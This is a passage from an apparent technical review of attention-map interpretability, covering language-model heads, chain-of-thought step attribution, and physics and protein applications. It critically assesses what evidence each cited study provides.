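Other heads did more than earlier studies had suggested. One was known for attending from a line break to the previous one, which helps the model work out the width of a line. On ordinary text, it also attended from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the maps nor the feature pairs had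 revealed.

One attention head was known for choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, which is too narrow a description of what it does. None of the examples that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. The head seems to find content that earlier layers have marked as relevant and that the model is about to repeat, such as a speaker's name in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues suspect that it has one general function, but they have no description precise enough to test.

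Luger and colleagues understood another head only in part. They constructed 185 sentences, each of which listed five cities as belonging to a country when one of them didn't. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the others. Its attention was harder to interpret in real text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia at the position of "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. For the other African countries they tried, the median was 0.27. This is an example of the mixing of information between positions that Brunner and colleagues measured in BERT.

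Luger and colleagues describe four obstacles to interpreting attention more fully:

- **Unknown units.** Researchers can approximate feed-forward layers with units that mostly have one meaning each. They have no equivalent for attention layers, so they study whole heads instead.
- **Several functions in one head.** The line-width head shows that one head can do unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity.
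- **One function across several heads.** A behaviour may make sense only when several heads are taken together, which is called superposition. Luger and colleagues suspect that this happens, but know of no confirmed example in a real language model.
- **Functions too complex for a short description.** A neuron in a feed-forward layer writes in a single direction. A head can compare and move information in dozens of directions at once, and some of its functions may need most of them.

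They also looked at one pair of tokens at a time, which hides rules such as "attend to a name if there is one, and otherwise to the first token". A head can carry out this rule just by giving names higher scores.

### Replacing heads with programs

A description of a head is easier to test if it is a program. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) showed a language model examples of each head's attention and asked it to write a Python function that predicts the attention matrix from the text alone. They did this for all 1,664 heads in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, at a cost of about $150. They then assigned each head the best-matching program from the collection for its model, which was usually one written for a different head.

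They scored the match between the real matrix $A$ and the predicted matrix $\hat A$ by dividing their overlap by their combined weight:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}$$

The main text gives average scores of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama, although an appendix lists 61% and 67% for the first two. BERT's heads were harder to match. A program can also score high without capturing how a head's attention depends on the text. If a head always puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token and 0.1 on a word that varies with the text, a program that always chooses the first token scores 0.9/1.1, or 82%.

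In a stronger test, Hayes and colleagues ran the models with the programs replacing the attention matrices of some heads, starting with the best-matched ones. On simple stories like those the programs were based on, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, replacing 30 to 40% of the heads did not significantly reduce performance.

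Part of the explanation is that some of these heads do very little. In TinyLlama, deleting up to about a quarter of all heads was no worse for perplexity than replacing them with programs. On the multiple-choice questions, deletion and replacement gave nearly the same results until about half of GPT-2's heads or a third of TinyLlama's had been changed. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the first heads changed in TinyLlama are mostly attention sinks. In GPT-2 and Llama, however, the programs kept perplexity lower than deletion did at every level tested, so they captured something that those models use.

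Programs from the wrong category were far more damaging than deletion, raising perplexity by more than 1,000% after replacing only 5 to 10% of the heads. This makes sense because a replaced head keeps its own output-value circuit and now writes information from the wrong tokens. The programs therefore describe which tokens heads attend to, while the trained parameters still determine what they write. Many heads also still lack a good program, since a substantial fraction scored below 60%.

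### Shifting attention on purpose

Kadem and Zheng describe a general move from plotting attention to intervening on heads. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) illustrates why this matters. GPT-2 has four heads that usually attend from a verb to its subject, so they seem to be how the model identifies the subject. Timkey and Linzen gave the model sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" fits the flower and "made" fits the bed, and then forced the four heads to attend from the verb only to "bed".

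On their scale, 1 means the model chooses between the two words as if the flower were the only noun, and 0 means it chooses as if the bed were. The average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the flower as the subject. They also compared the four heads with random sets of four other heads. The random heads had a larger effect in 12.3% of simulations on these word pairs, too often to show that the subject heads are special. On a measure that used the whole next-word distribution, the figure was 3.5%, just under their 5% threshold. The heads probably contribute, but information about the subject must also reach the prediction in other ways. The test covered 48 sentences and one small model, so the results may differ for other grammatical relations or larger models.

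Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, shifted attention throughout the model. Attention falls with distance, and they proposed that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help to carry information across the gap. If so, more attention to these function tokens should help the model use earlier text. They added a constant $\delta$ to the score of every function token in every head:

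$$A'=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}+B\right),\qquad B_j=\begin{cases}\delta&\text{if token }j\text{ is a function token}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $\delta=2$, attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16 to 24%. The predicted improvement mostly failed to appear:

| Model | Effect of shifting attention |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA, 1 billion parameters | No significant improvement |
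| LLaMA, 3 billion parameters | Up to 5.0 percentage points worse, in only two runs |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 1.6 points better at 10–30 tokens, 0.3 points worse at 40–90 tokens |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens help through the information in their vectors, not through the amount of attention they receive. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems. They confirmed the shift only at a distance of five tokens, so they can't be sure that it occurred at 40 to 90 tokens. They also don't clearly define the outcome. Their formula for "degradation" measures how attention falls with distance, and if the percentages in the table refer to that, we can infer little from them about the model's predictions.

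A second experiment tested whether models could recall a name from earlier text when three other names competed with it. Dangal and Shakya cite it as evidence against a role for attention, but one comparison suggests that attention helped. OPT's attention falls more slowly with distance than that of the smaller LLaMA, and at 80 tokens OPT ranked the right name first in 84.0% of trials, compared with 58.5% for LLaMA. This difference is consistent with long-distance attention helping recall, although the models differ in many other ways. Timkey and Linzen's result is more convincing because they directed attention to a specific wrong word and measured a specific change in the prediction.

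### Finding the steps that matter in written reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of steps before they answer. Looking for the important steps with attention takes little compute, since a step that later steps depend on should receive attention from them. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tested this on 20 chains from a 14-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems. They averaged each head's attention between every pair of sentences and looked for "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. They then scored each sentence by the average attention it received from the 16 most concentrated heads, excluding attention from the sentences closest to it.

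They compared this with resampling. For each sentence, they let the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it, and compared the final answers. From the first set, they counted only continuations whose opening sentence differed in meaning from the original. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four digits for each 6, which leads to the wrong answer, 20. Sentence 13 began a conversion to decimal instead, and the chance of reaching the right answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately after sentence 13 would have missed this effect, because the model had not yet done the useful calculation.

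A sentence's attention score correlated only weakly (0.22) with its resampling effect on later sentences. Both methods gave high scores to sentences that make a plan or turn back from an earlier idea. Sentences that check earlier work also got a lot of attention, but resampling showed that they had little effect on the final answer. Bogdan and colleagues add that a sentence's position in the chain affects its attention score, so some of the agreement may have nothing to do with reasoning.

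They also removed the receiver heads. Removing 512 of the model's 1,920 heads in order of concentration reduced accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7%, while removing as many other heads, drawn almost entirely at random from the same layers, reduced it to 37.3%. Removing 128 heads made no significant difference in either case. The receiver heads seem to matter more than other heads, but this doesn't show that the particular sentences they attend to matter.

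Removing a sentence measures something different from resampling it. Resampling lets the model write something else, so a step scores low if the model would have reached the same answer anyway. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly from any point in the chain, so no step is necessary to reach the answer. Removal keeps the later text fixed and measures how much less probable that text becomes, which shows whether the chain as written depends on the step.

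Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used removal in a method called AttriCoT. It takes out one step at a time, measures the change in the probability of every later step, and fits a linear model to the results. A chain with 100 steps needs about 100 extra forward passes, compared with thousands of newly written chains for resampling. They also tried a cheaper method that sets the attention to a step to zero in a single layer and estimates the effect on the output with a short substitute for the rest of the network. To compare methods, they ran a deletion test on the steps and measured how much the probability of a later step fell. These are the results on school mathematics problems, where higher is better:

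| Method | DS-Llama 8B | DS-Qwen 14B | DS-Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| Hiding each sentence, as in *Thought Anchors* | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Best ranking by a language model that reads the chain | 136 | 154 | 62 | 72 |
| Best single-layer attention method | 107 | 111 | 66 | 58 |

The test favours AttriCoT, which also works by removing steps and measuring probabilities. Even so, the attention method did far worse than hiding a sentence throughout the network. The attention method covers only one layer, so it misses the information that a step passes on in the others. Wei and colleagues didn't test raw attention weights, so their result applies to an intervention on attention that takes little compute, rather than to attention maps.

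Other work compares attention with judgments by people or language models about which sentences or steps matter. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about what characters in a story believe. In 89 of 100 examples, the three sentences with the most last-layer attention included the ones that people had marked as sufficient for the answer. *ATTNPO* (2026) looked for heads that attend to essential steps and ignore redundant ones, using labels that three language models agreed on. Both comparisons measure plausibility, because neither the human markings nor the labels show what the studied model relied on.

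There is direct evidence that reading a chain is a poor way to find its important steps. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) removed as many steps as they could while the model still reached the right answer. They tried removing steps in an order based on gradients, an order chosen by a language model that had read the chain, or a random order. A better order should leave fewer steps. On one set of competition problems, the gradient order left 23 to 28% of the steps, the language model's order 32 to 41%, and random order 24 to 32%. The language model's order did worse than random order, although the random version had an advantage because it included an attempt to remove every step.

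Nikankin and colleagues also trained small classifiers to recognise the important steps from the model's internal vectors. The classifiers were right at least 80% of the time, compared with at most 60% for the language model reading the text. They used only vectors computed before the model wrote the later steps, so a step's importance was partly predictable before any later step could attend to it. The importance labels came from the gradient-based removals, which may have made them easier to predict from the vectors. But these results give little reason to trust an attention map just because it highlights the steps a reader would choose.

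### Matching the claim to the evidence

Attention maps alone can support claims about where a head looks. Claims about the reasoning itself need more:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The head attended to the token after an earlier "D" | Its attention weights on that text |
| The head copied that token into the prediction | Its output-value circuit, and a test that removes the head |
| The model finds a verb's subject through these heads | Redirecting their attention, with other heads for comparison |
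| A later step, as written, depends on step 13 | Removing or hiding step 13 |
| The model would have answered differently without step 13 | Resampling from that point |

Attention can't show that a written chain of thought is a complete or faithful account of how the model reached its answer. Some of the computation never appears in the text. Low attention to a hint in the question also doesn't show that the model ignored the hint. To test whether the model used it, a researcher has to change or remove the hint and have the model write its reasoning again.

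## Checking attention in physics and materials science

In physics, researchers can often check attention maps against a known answer. Someone who simulates a spectrum chooses where its peaks are, and someone who simulates a particle collision knows which particle came from which decay. For real materials, established theory at least predicts which regions should matter. No such check exists when a language model solves a mathematics problem, because nobody knows in advance which sentences it will rely on.

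Wetzel and colleagues distinguish verifying a concept that researchers already have in mind from discovering a new one. Studies of attention in physics mostly verify known concepts, which is a sensible place to start because a method that misses known physics is unlikely to reveal new physics. But known physics describes the data, and a model can predict well from something that only correlates with the right answer, as the chest X-ray classifiers did. Even when attention matches known physics, an ablation is needed to show what the model used.

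### A peak with a known position

In *Attention-Based Explainability for Structure-Property Relationships*, Slautin, Pratiush and colleagues trained a small transformer on artificial spectra. Each spectrum is the sum of three bell-shaped (Gaussian) peaks and some noise:

$$S(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{3}A_i\exp\left(-\frac{(x-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)+\varepsilon$$

The model predicts $A_1$, the height of the first peak, which varies between 0.5 and 2. The peaks don't overlap, so only the region around $\mu_1$ matters. Each point of the spectrum is a token. The model passes the tokens through one attention layer and a feed-forward network, averages over all of them, and applies a linear output layer. On 500 new spectra, its typical error was about 0.05, or 4% of the average height.

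They averaged the weights each point received from all points to get its attention score. For SHAP, which compares the input with other examples, they used the absolute value of each point's score. They then fitted a single Gaussian to each curve of scores and compared that Gaussian with the true first peak.

| Property of the first peak | Attention | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Position, typical error | 0.08 (about 3%) | 0.31 (about 13%) |
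| Position, correlation with the truth | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Height | No correlation | Clear linear correlation |
| Width | No consistent relationship | No consistent relationship |

SHAP did even worse on position than it appears from the table. An error of 0.08 and a correlation of 0.97 can occur together only if the standard deviation of the true positions was about 0.33 or less. Always guessing the average position would therefore have given an error of at most about 0.33, so SHAP's error of 0.31 was at best slightly better.

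SHAP scores each point by comparing the spectrum with others, which may explain this. Suppose the first peak is usually near 2.5 but is at 2 in one spectrum. The missing signal at 2.5 also affects the prediction, so SHAP can give that point a large negative score. Taking absolute values makes this score look like the one for the peak at 2, and a single Gaussian fitted to both would be centred between them. The SHAP scores would then correctly measure each point's contribution to the prediction but give a poor estimate of the peak's position. Keeping the signs or fitting two Gaussians would help to test this explanation.

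The result for height has a simpler explanation. Each row of attention weights adds up to 1, so the averaged scores of all points also add up to 1, however tall the peak is. SHAP's scores reflect how much a spectrum differs from the average spectrum, so they can grow with the peak.

This is good evidence that attention can find the relevant region in a shallow model, but weaker evidence that it does so better than SHAP. The comparison depends on the Gaussian fit, and Slautin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no theoretical reason for the scores to follow a Gaussian. Comparing the share of each method's total score that falls within the first peak would have been fairer. Slautin and colleagues also didn't test whether the prediction changed when they flattened the peak or made the attention uniform. Each point's own value reaches the feed-forward network through the residual stream,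 so the attention weights may matter less to the prediction than their neat curve suggests.

*SPEAR* uses artificial spectra of the same kind but changes how the model learns. One parameter controls how narrowly attention can focus, and a penalty discourages large jumps in attention between neighbouring points. The resulting attention maps are easier to read. But the Gaussian peaks in these spectra are smooth, so the benchmark favours a method that smooths attention. A narrow line beside a broad, irrelevant peak would be a harder test.

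### A ferroelectric film

Slautin and colleagues then applied both methods to measurements of a lead titanate film. The material is ferroelectric, meaning a voltage can reverse its electric polarisation. The film contains domains, regions where the polarisation points one way. It points up or down in c-domains and lies in the plane of the film in a-domains. The model received a patch of the polarisation map, 9 by 9 pixels or about 100 nanometres across, and predicted a property measured at the patch's centre with the tip of a scanning microscope.

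They trained it to predict four properties:

- the area of the switching loop, which reflects the work needed to reverse the polarisation;
- the coercive voltage, at which the polarisation reverses;
- the bias, which is how far the loop is shifted towards positive or negative voltage;
- the resonance frequency of the tip in contact with the film.

On average, attention and SHAP both emphasised the central pixels for loop area and bias, but much less for coercive voltage. For resonance frequency, attention was slightly higher in the centre, while SHAP's scores were almost uniform. Slautin and colleagues attribute the central emphasis largely to the geometry of the experiment, because the tip is always at the centre of the patch. Any reasonable method should detect this emphasis, so the agreement is only weak support for either method.

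Maps of individual patches were more informative. For resonance frequency, more pixels received high attention along the walls between a-domains and c-domains, where the film's stiffness changes. At walls between c-domains of opposite polarisation, where stiffness hardly changes, relative attention to the centre fell. For bias, the maps followed the shapes of the c-domains, which fits the theory that built-in electric fields shift the loop differently in each. These maps used only attention, and noise made some of them hard to read, especially for coercive voltage.

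In another experiment, a separate network compressed each patch into a few numbers, and the transformer made its predictions from those. With three of these numbers as input, attention changed in steps while SHAP's scores varied gradually. Slautin and colleagues suggest that attention is less suited to such short inputs. With eleven, the two methods' average scores were correlated. For predictions of bias, both gave higher scores to the numbers that varied slowly across the film, which mainly reflect the c-domains.

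Slautin and colleagues conclude that attention works notably better here than in language, although they accept that its basic limitations still apply. They credit their simpler model and the more direct relationship between a material's structure and its properties. The first reason is convincing because, with a single attention layer, each weight still refers to a real pixel. The second is harder to assess because the comparison with language changes both the model and the data. Training a 12-layer model on the same film would help separate the two. There is also no known correct map for the film, so a map that fits the theory is plausible but may not be faithful.

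Materials science commonly uses deeper models, such as CrabNet, which uses attention to predict a compound's properties from its chemical composition. Researchers read its attention as showing which elements matter. The survey *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) warns that small changes to the input or a different random seed can change which parts of a structure or spectrum an explanation highlights. It recommends combining attention with perturbation tests or physical constraints.

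### Three kinds of evidence on cosmic rays

Erdmann, Langner and colleagues (2025), in *What exactly did the Transformer learn from our physics data?*, examined two transformers trained on simulated cosmic rays, which are fast atomic nuclei from space. When a cosmic ray hits the atmosphere, it produces a shower of particles, which a hexagonal grid of sensors on the ground records. The first transformer takes one token per sensor and estimates quantities related to the nucleus's mass. Its design doesn't specify how the sensors are arranged, so it has to learn a position vector of 130 numbers for each one.

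Erdmann and colleagues compared these vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. The six sensors around the most strongly hit one had nearly identical vectors. In the next ring of twelve sensors, every second vector matched. In a hexagonal grid, those six are two spacings from the centre, and the six between them are about 1.7. The vectors therefore seem to reflect distance from the centre, as they should for a shower that looks much the same from every side.

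This finding comes from inspecting the weights, so it holds for every input, unlike one based on a single attention map. But the vectors don't show which sensors mattered for a particular shower, or whether the symmetry improves the estimates.

The second transformer receives about 4,000 cosmic rays at a time. In the simulations, 10% are signal rays from a catalogue of galaxies and the rest are background. The transformer's output helps another network adjust a model of our galaxy's magnetic field, which bends the rays' paths. Erdmann and colleagues added up the attention each ray received. Each of the eight heads concentrated on a particular region of the sky, and the highest attention was slightly displaced from the galaxies, as expected from magnetic bending. In 1,000 simulated skies, the total attention on the signal rays was clearly separated from the total on an equally large random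 sample of background rays. The separation was strongest in head 2 and somewhat weaker in heads 6 and 8.

Only the attention maps identify individual rays, but the comparison doesn't show that attention distinguishes signal rays from background rays. The galaxies are in the same places in every simulation, while the background comes from the whole sky, so a head that always attended to a region near one galaxy could produce much the same result. Erdmann and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer would look for rays with the same properties even in a sky without these sources. Comparing the attention given to signal and background rays of similar direction and energy would be a better test.

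The third kind of evidence, integrated gradients, indicated that direction contributed most to the attention, while energy and shower depth contributed less. An attention map can't show this, because each ray is one token and receives a single weight for all its properties together. The result also strengthens the suspicion that the heads mainly select regions of the sky.

A full attention matrix for 4,000 rays has 16 million entries per head, which was too much for the team's hardware. They instead used a Nyströmformer, which computes attention approximately, and reconstructed the full matrix from it. The maps therefore record the computation less directly than ordinary attention weights do. Erdmann and colleagues also did not remove the most attended rays and recalculate the magnetic field, an ablation that would show whether the result depended on those rays.

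### Attention between the particles of a jet

A jet is a narrow spray of particles from a high-energy collision, and jet tagging means identifying what kind of particle started it. The Particle Transformer, a leading model for this task, treats each particle in the jet as a token. It adds a matrix $U$ to the attention scores, computed from physical quantities such as the angle between two particles and their combined mass:

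$$A=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}+U\right)$$

Wang, Gandrakota and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Transformers for Jet Tagging*, found that nearly all attention weights in a trained Particle Transformer were close to 0 or 1. They concluded that each particle generally attends to at most one other. They also limited how many particles each token could attend to, without retraining the model:

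| Maximum number of particles | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 77.0% |
| 2 | 79.8% |
| 10 | 85.1% |
| 30 | 86.0% |
| 128 (no limit) | 86.1% |

The first and last rows differ by 9 percentage points, so attention to one particle cannot explain the whole result. The difference must come from attention that the near-binary description omits.

Wang and colleagues also looked for known physics in the final layer. Some top quarks decay into a lepton (an electron or a muon) along with other particles, and the lepton is a strong clue to the type of jet. Heads in the trained model often gave the lepton nearly all of their attention or almost none, unlike heads in an untrained model. Wang and colleagues take both extremes as evidence that the model learned relevant physics. Nearly full attention may be evidence of this, but it is doubtful that near-zero attention is. If all the particles in a head attend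 to the same target, the lepton gets all of the attention or none, regardless of why they attend to that target. Comparing the lepton with another particle of similar momentum in the trained model would be more informative.

In *Why is Attention Sparse in Particle Transformer?*, Legge, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the near-binary pattern comes from the queries and keys or from $U$. Setting $U$ to zero in the trained model cut accuracy from 86.1% to 40.5%, even though the query-key scores were often 10,000 to 100,000 times larger than the entries of $U$. Adding $U$ changed which particle had the highest score in only 3.6% of cases, but such a change affected 85.4% of tokens at least once somewhere in the network.

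The ratio was also misleading because softmax ignores any amount that all the scores in a row share, however large. The model trained with $U$ relied on it, but a model trained without it from the start reached 84.9%, so the task can be done almost as well without $U$. The near-binary pattern was absent from a model trained on another standard set of top-quark jets.

Esmail, Hammad and Nojiri (2025), in *IAFormer*, replaced the queries and keys with six physical quantities for each pair of particles, collected in $I$:

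$$A=\text{softmax}(W_1I)-\beta\,\text{softmax}(W_2I)$$

The model learns $W_1$, $W_2$ and $\beta$. Subtracting the second map suppresses attention to less relevant particles. The model had a tenth as many parameters as a plain transformer but was slightly better at recognising top quarks, and its final attention maps were concentrated on fewer tokens.

The design links attention to quantities that physicists understand, but Esmail and colleagues warn that tokens in the last layer are mixtures of particles, and that the subtraction can make attention scores negative, so the scores can't be read as shares. Their published maps also cover 10,000 jets at once, with particles ordered by momentum. The fifth particle, for example, may belong to a different part of the decay in each jet, so these maps can't show whether attention follows the decay.

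### Removing heads from a jet tagger

In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) tested whether the heads with the most physically meaningful maps are the ones that matter to the model. They trained a small Particle Transformer with 16 particle-attention heads to recognise top quarks. A top quark's decay usually includes a W boson, whose products form pairs with a large combined mass, so a physicist would expect the important heads to attend to heavy pairs.

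Rai and Ganguly removed one head at a time and measured how far the log-odds of "top quark" fell for real top-quark jets. The largest drop, 1.49, came from a first-layer head that attends to low-energy particles close together. Its attention weights had a −0.43 correlation with the logarithm of a pair's squared mass. The second-largest drop, 1.47, came from a head that favours heavy pairs, with a correlation of 0.45. Choosing heads by how well their maps fit the physics would have found only the second. Rai and Ganguly suggest that the first head summarises the soft radiation so that later heads can detect the heavy pairs against it. This is reasonable, but they didn't test it separately.

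The ranking of heads was stable across five trained models, but single-head ablation can still mislead. Removing the most important head together with another first-layer head lowered the log-odds by 0.73, about half as much as removing the most important head alone. The two heads' effects on the output seem to offset each other, so removing one leaves the other's effect unopposed. Rai and Ganguly call the heads redundant, but if each could replace the other, removing both should do more damage than removing one.

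They also kept only selected heads and measured the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random top-quark jet above a random background jet. Guessing would score 0.5, and the full model scored 0.979. Six selected heads scored 0.953, better than 96% of 200 random sets of six. The most important head alone scored 0.868, which they describe as 88.6% of the full model's performance. That overstates its role, since guessing would score 51% by the same measure. A linear classifier using only the particles' starting vectors, before any attention, scored 0.918. Without a score for the model with all 16 heads removed, it isn't clear how much this head adds.

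Another test compared correlation with intervention. In the four heads examined in detail, attention correlated more strongly with a pair's mass than with $k_T$, a measure of the pair's relative momentum. Yet setting the logarithm of $k_T$ to zero changed the model's average output more than doing the same for any of the other three pair quantities. The model still receives a particular value when a logarithm is set to zero, so part of the change may come from unusual inputs. The comparison still shows why a correlation between attention and a physical quantity can't establish that the prediction depends most on that quantity.

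### Electrons on a lattice

Zhang and von Delft designed a transformer for studying interacting electrons, aiming to make its attention maps easier to interpret. They used 9,000 simulated snapshots of an 8-by-8 lattice, in which each site holds zero, one or two electrons. The model was trained to identify which of nine combinations of temperature and electron density each snapshot came from. The researchers compared an ordinary transformer with a version that applies the feed-forward network only after both attention layers.

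In the postponed version, the output of the attention layers splits exactly into the four parts that attention rollout only approximates, so a researcher can calculate each part. The feed-forward network after the attention layers still prevents an exact division of the prediction. Zhang and von Delft compare the maps to a Markov process, in which properties spread between sites with given probabilities. The comparison is imperfect because the value matrices also change what spreads.

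The simpler version classified 83% of new snapshots correctly, almost the same accuracy as the ordinary transformer. In most of its errors, it confused one temperature with another at the same electron density. Models whose attention depended only on the distance between sites did consistently worse, so on this task it helps for attention to respond to the electrons rather than depend on distance alone.

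The model multiplies attention by a factor that falls with distance, so some of the preference for nearby sites in the maps is built in and isn't a discovery about electrons. As written in the paper, the formulas also apply softmax twice. The second softmax receives numbers between 0 and 1, so no weight in a row could be more than about 2.7 times another. A faint map would then result from the design and wouldn't show that the electrons are only weakly related.

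### When the map stops depending on the input

Rende and Viteritti (2024), in *Are queries and keys always relevant?*, studied a case in which training removes the attention weights' dependence on the input. They used transformers to approximate the ground state, or lowest-energy state, of a lattice of quantum spins. The input is one arrangement of up and down spins, divided into 2-by-2 patches, and the output is that arrangement's amplitude in the wave function. Training lowers the energy, which cannot fall below the true ground-state energy, so the quality of the result is easy to judge.

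They compared three kinds of attention. The first combines queries, keys and relative position inside the softmax, and the second adds a learned position term after the softmax. The third has no queries, keys or softmax, and its weight between patches $i$ and $j$ is a learned number, $p_{i-j}$.

| Attention | Energy, 6×6 lattice | Energy, 10×10 lattice | Training time, 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position inside softmax | −0.503182 | −0.497025 | 28 hours |
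| Position added after softmax | −0.503243 | −0.497108 | 28 hours |
| Position only | −0.503216 | −0.497184 | 12.5 hours |
| Reference energy | −0.503810 | −0.497715 | |

All three came within 0.14% of the reference energies, and position-only attention took less than half the time on the larger lattice. Rende and Viteritti then plotted the attention maps of single-layer models with queries and keys. The maps differed between spin arrangements before training but were practically identical afterwards, so the models had learned attention weights that hardly depended on the spins.

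Like the fixed patterns in RoBERTa, such a map can't explain why two inputs get different outputs, but it may still describe the material. Rende and Viteritti worked out an exact example using the Shastry-Sutherland model, whose ground state over a range of couplings consists of independent pairs of spins. They set the parameters of a simplified one-layer transformer by hand to reproduce this state. One head links spins within a patch, and the other links each patch to the patch that holds its partner spin. Patches with no correlated spins get a weight of zero.

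They argue that large systems should generally behave this way. Spins far enough apart are uncorrelated, so the weight between them should be close to zero whatever their values. The simplest way to guarantee this is to set the queries and keys to zero, so that the weights depend only on position. The argument is persuasive for distant spins, but it doesn't by itself explain why the weights between nearby spins stop depending on their values. The exact example also shows only that attention can represent correlations, not that training will find that solution or that every large weight in a trained model marks a correlation.

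Position-only attention also makes it harder to distinguish built-in explanation from weight inspection. Each attention weight $p_{i-j}$ is itself a trained parameter and is the same for every input. *Convolutional transformer wave functions* (2025) points out that such a layer is essentially two consecutive convolutions, each of which applies one learned filter at every position. The layer's attention map shows one of these two filters.

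## Checking attention in protein and gene models

Biologists can also check attention maps against known answers, but the answers vary in quality. Experiments have determined the three-dimensional structures of many thousands of proteins, which show which amino acids touch, and attention identifies these contacts well. Databases of which genes control which others contain only a fraction of the true relationships. Attention looks promising for identifying these relationships, but less so when compared with much simpler scores.

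### Why a protein model should learn contacts

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, so amino acids far apart in the chain can end up side by side. If a mutation makes one of two touching amino acids larger, the protein may keep its shape only if the other becomes smaller. Touching pairs therefore tend to change together during evolution. Protein language models learn to fill in hidden amino acids in millions of sequences, and attention can help by bringing in information about an amino acid's neighbours in the folded protein.

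Most of the studies below count two amino acids as a contact if they lie within 8 ångströms (0.8 nanometres) of each other. They focus on long-range contacts, between amino acids at least 24 positions apart in the chain, which are the hardest to predict. To score a method on a protein of $L$ amino acids, researchers take the method's $L$ or $L/2$ highest-scoring pairs and calculate the precision, the share that are real contacts.

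### Reading contacts from attention heads

In 2020, Rao, Meier and colleagues extracted contacts from the attention of ESM-1b, a protein model with 650 million parameters, in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*. They processed each head's map in three steps:

1. They made the map symmetric, because if one amino acid touches another, the reverse is also true.
2. They subtracted the score that each pair would be expected to have from its row and column alone. With $F$ as the symmetric map, the corrected score is $F_{ij}-\bar F_i\bar F_j/\bar F$, where the bars denote the averages of row $i$, column $j$ and the whole map.
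3. They combined the corrected maps with a logistic regression, which gives each head one weight and sets many of the weights to zero.

The correction in the second step can change the ranking. Suppose the whole map averages 0.01. If a pair scores 0.09 and its row and column average 0.04 and 0.02, its expected score is 0.08 and its corrected score is 0.01. If another pair scores 0.05 and its row and column both average 0.01, its corrected score is 0.04, so it now ranks higher. The correction should also remove much of the stripe that an attention sink leaves.

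Rao and colleagues fitted the regression to 20 proteins with known structures and tested it on 14,842 others. They compared it with Gremlin, an established method that fits a separate statistical model to each protein's evolutionary relatives.

| Method | Precision of the top $L$ long-range pairs |
|---|---|
| Single best head | 29.3% |
| Average of the best 5 heads | 35.0% |
| Average of the best 10 heads | 38.5% |
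| Regression fitted to 1 protein | 39.2% |
| Regression fitted to 20 proteins | 41.1% |
| Gremlin, with ESM-1b's training sequences | 31.3% |
| Gremlin, with a larger collection of sequences | 39.3% |

The row for one protein is the most informative, because a single example is not enough to learn the general rules of protein structure. The attention weights must already contain that information, and the regression only has to select the right heads.

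However, the method needs known contacts, as did choosing the best 1, 5 or 10 heads. Only about 100 of ESM-1b's 660 heads got a nonzero weight, so a head picked for its striking map could easily have nothing to do with contacts. The method's precision also depends on the model. With the same 20 proteins, it was only 13.2% for a six-layer model and 11.2% for an early protein transformer called TAPE.

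### The categorical Jacobian

The post hoc alternative needs no known structures. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) introduced it as the "categorical Jacobian" in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*. The idea is to replace an amino acid and see which of the model's other predictions change. If $z_{j,a}(x)$ is the model's score for amino acid $a$ at position $j$, and $x_{i\to b}$ is the protein with amino acid $b$ substituted at position $i$, then

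$$J_{i,b,j,a}=z_{j,a}(x_{i\to b})-z_{j,a}(x)$$

For each pair of positions, this gives a 20-by-20 table of numbers. Centring the numbers, squaring them, adding up the squares and taking the square root gives a single score per pair. The same row-and-column correction as before then turns these scores into a contact map. A protein of 200 amino acids has 19 possible substitutions at each position, so the calculation takes 3,801 forward passes, including one for the original sequence.

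This resembles leave-one-out, but each altered input is a complete sequence instead of one with a gap. Zhang and colleagues also tried an ordinary numerical derivative, which changes the input slightly, and found that very small changes hardly affected the output. Larger changes gave better contact maps, and swapping in a different amino acid gave the best ones. Relying on gradients here would therefore have missed much of what the model had learned.

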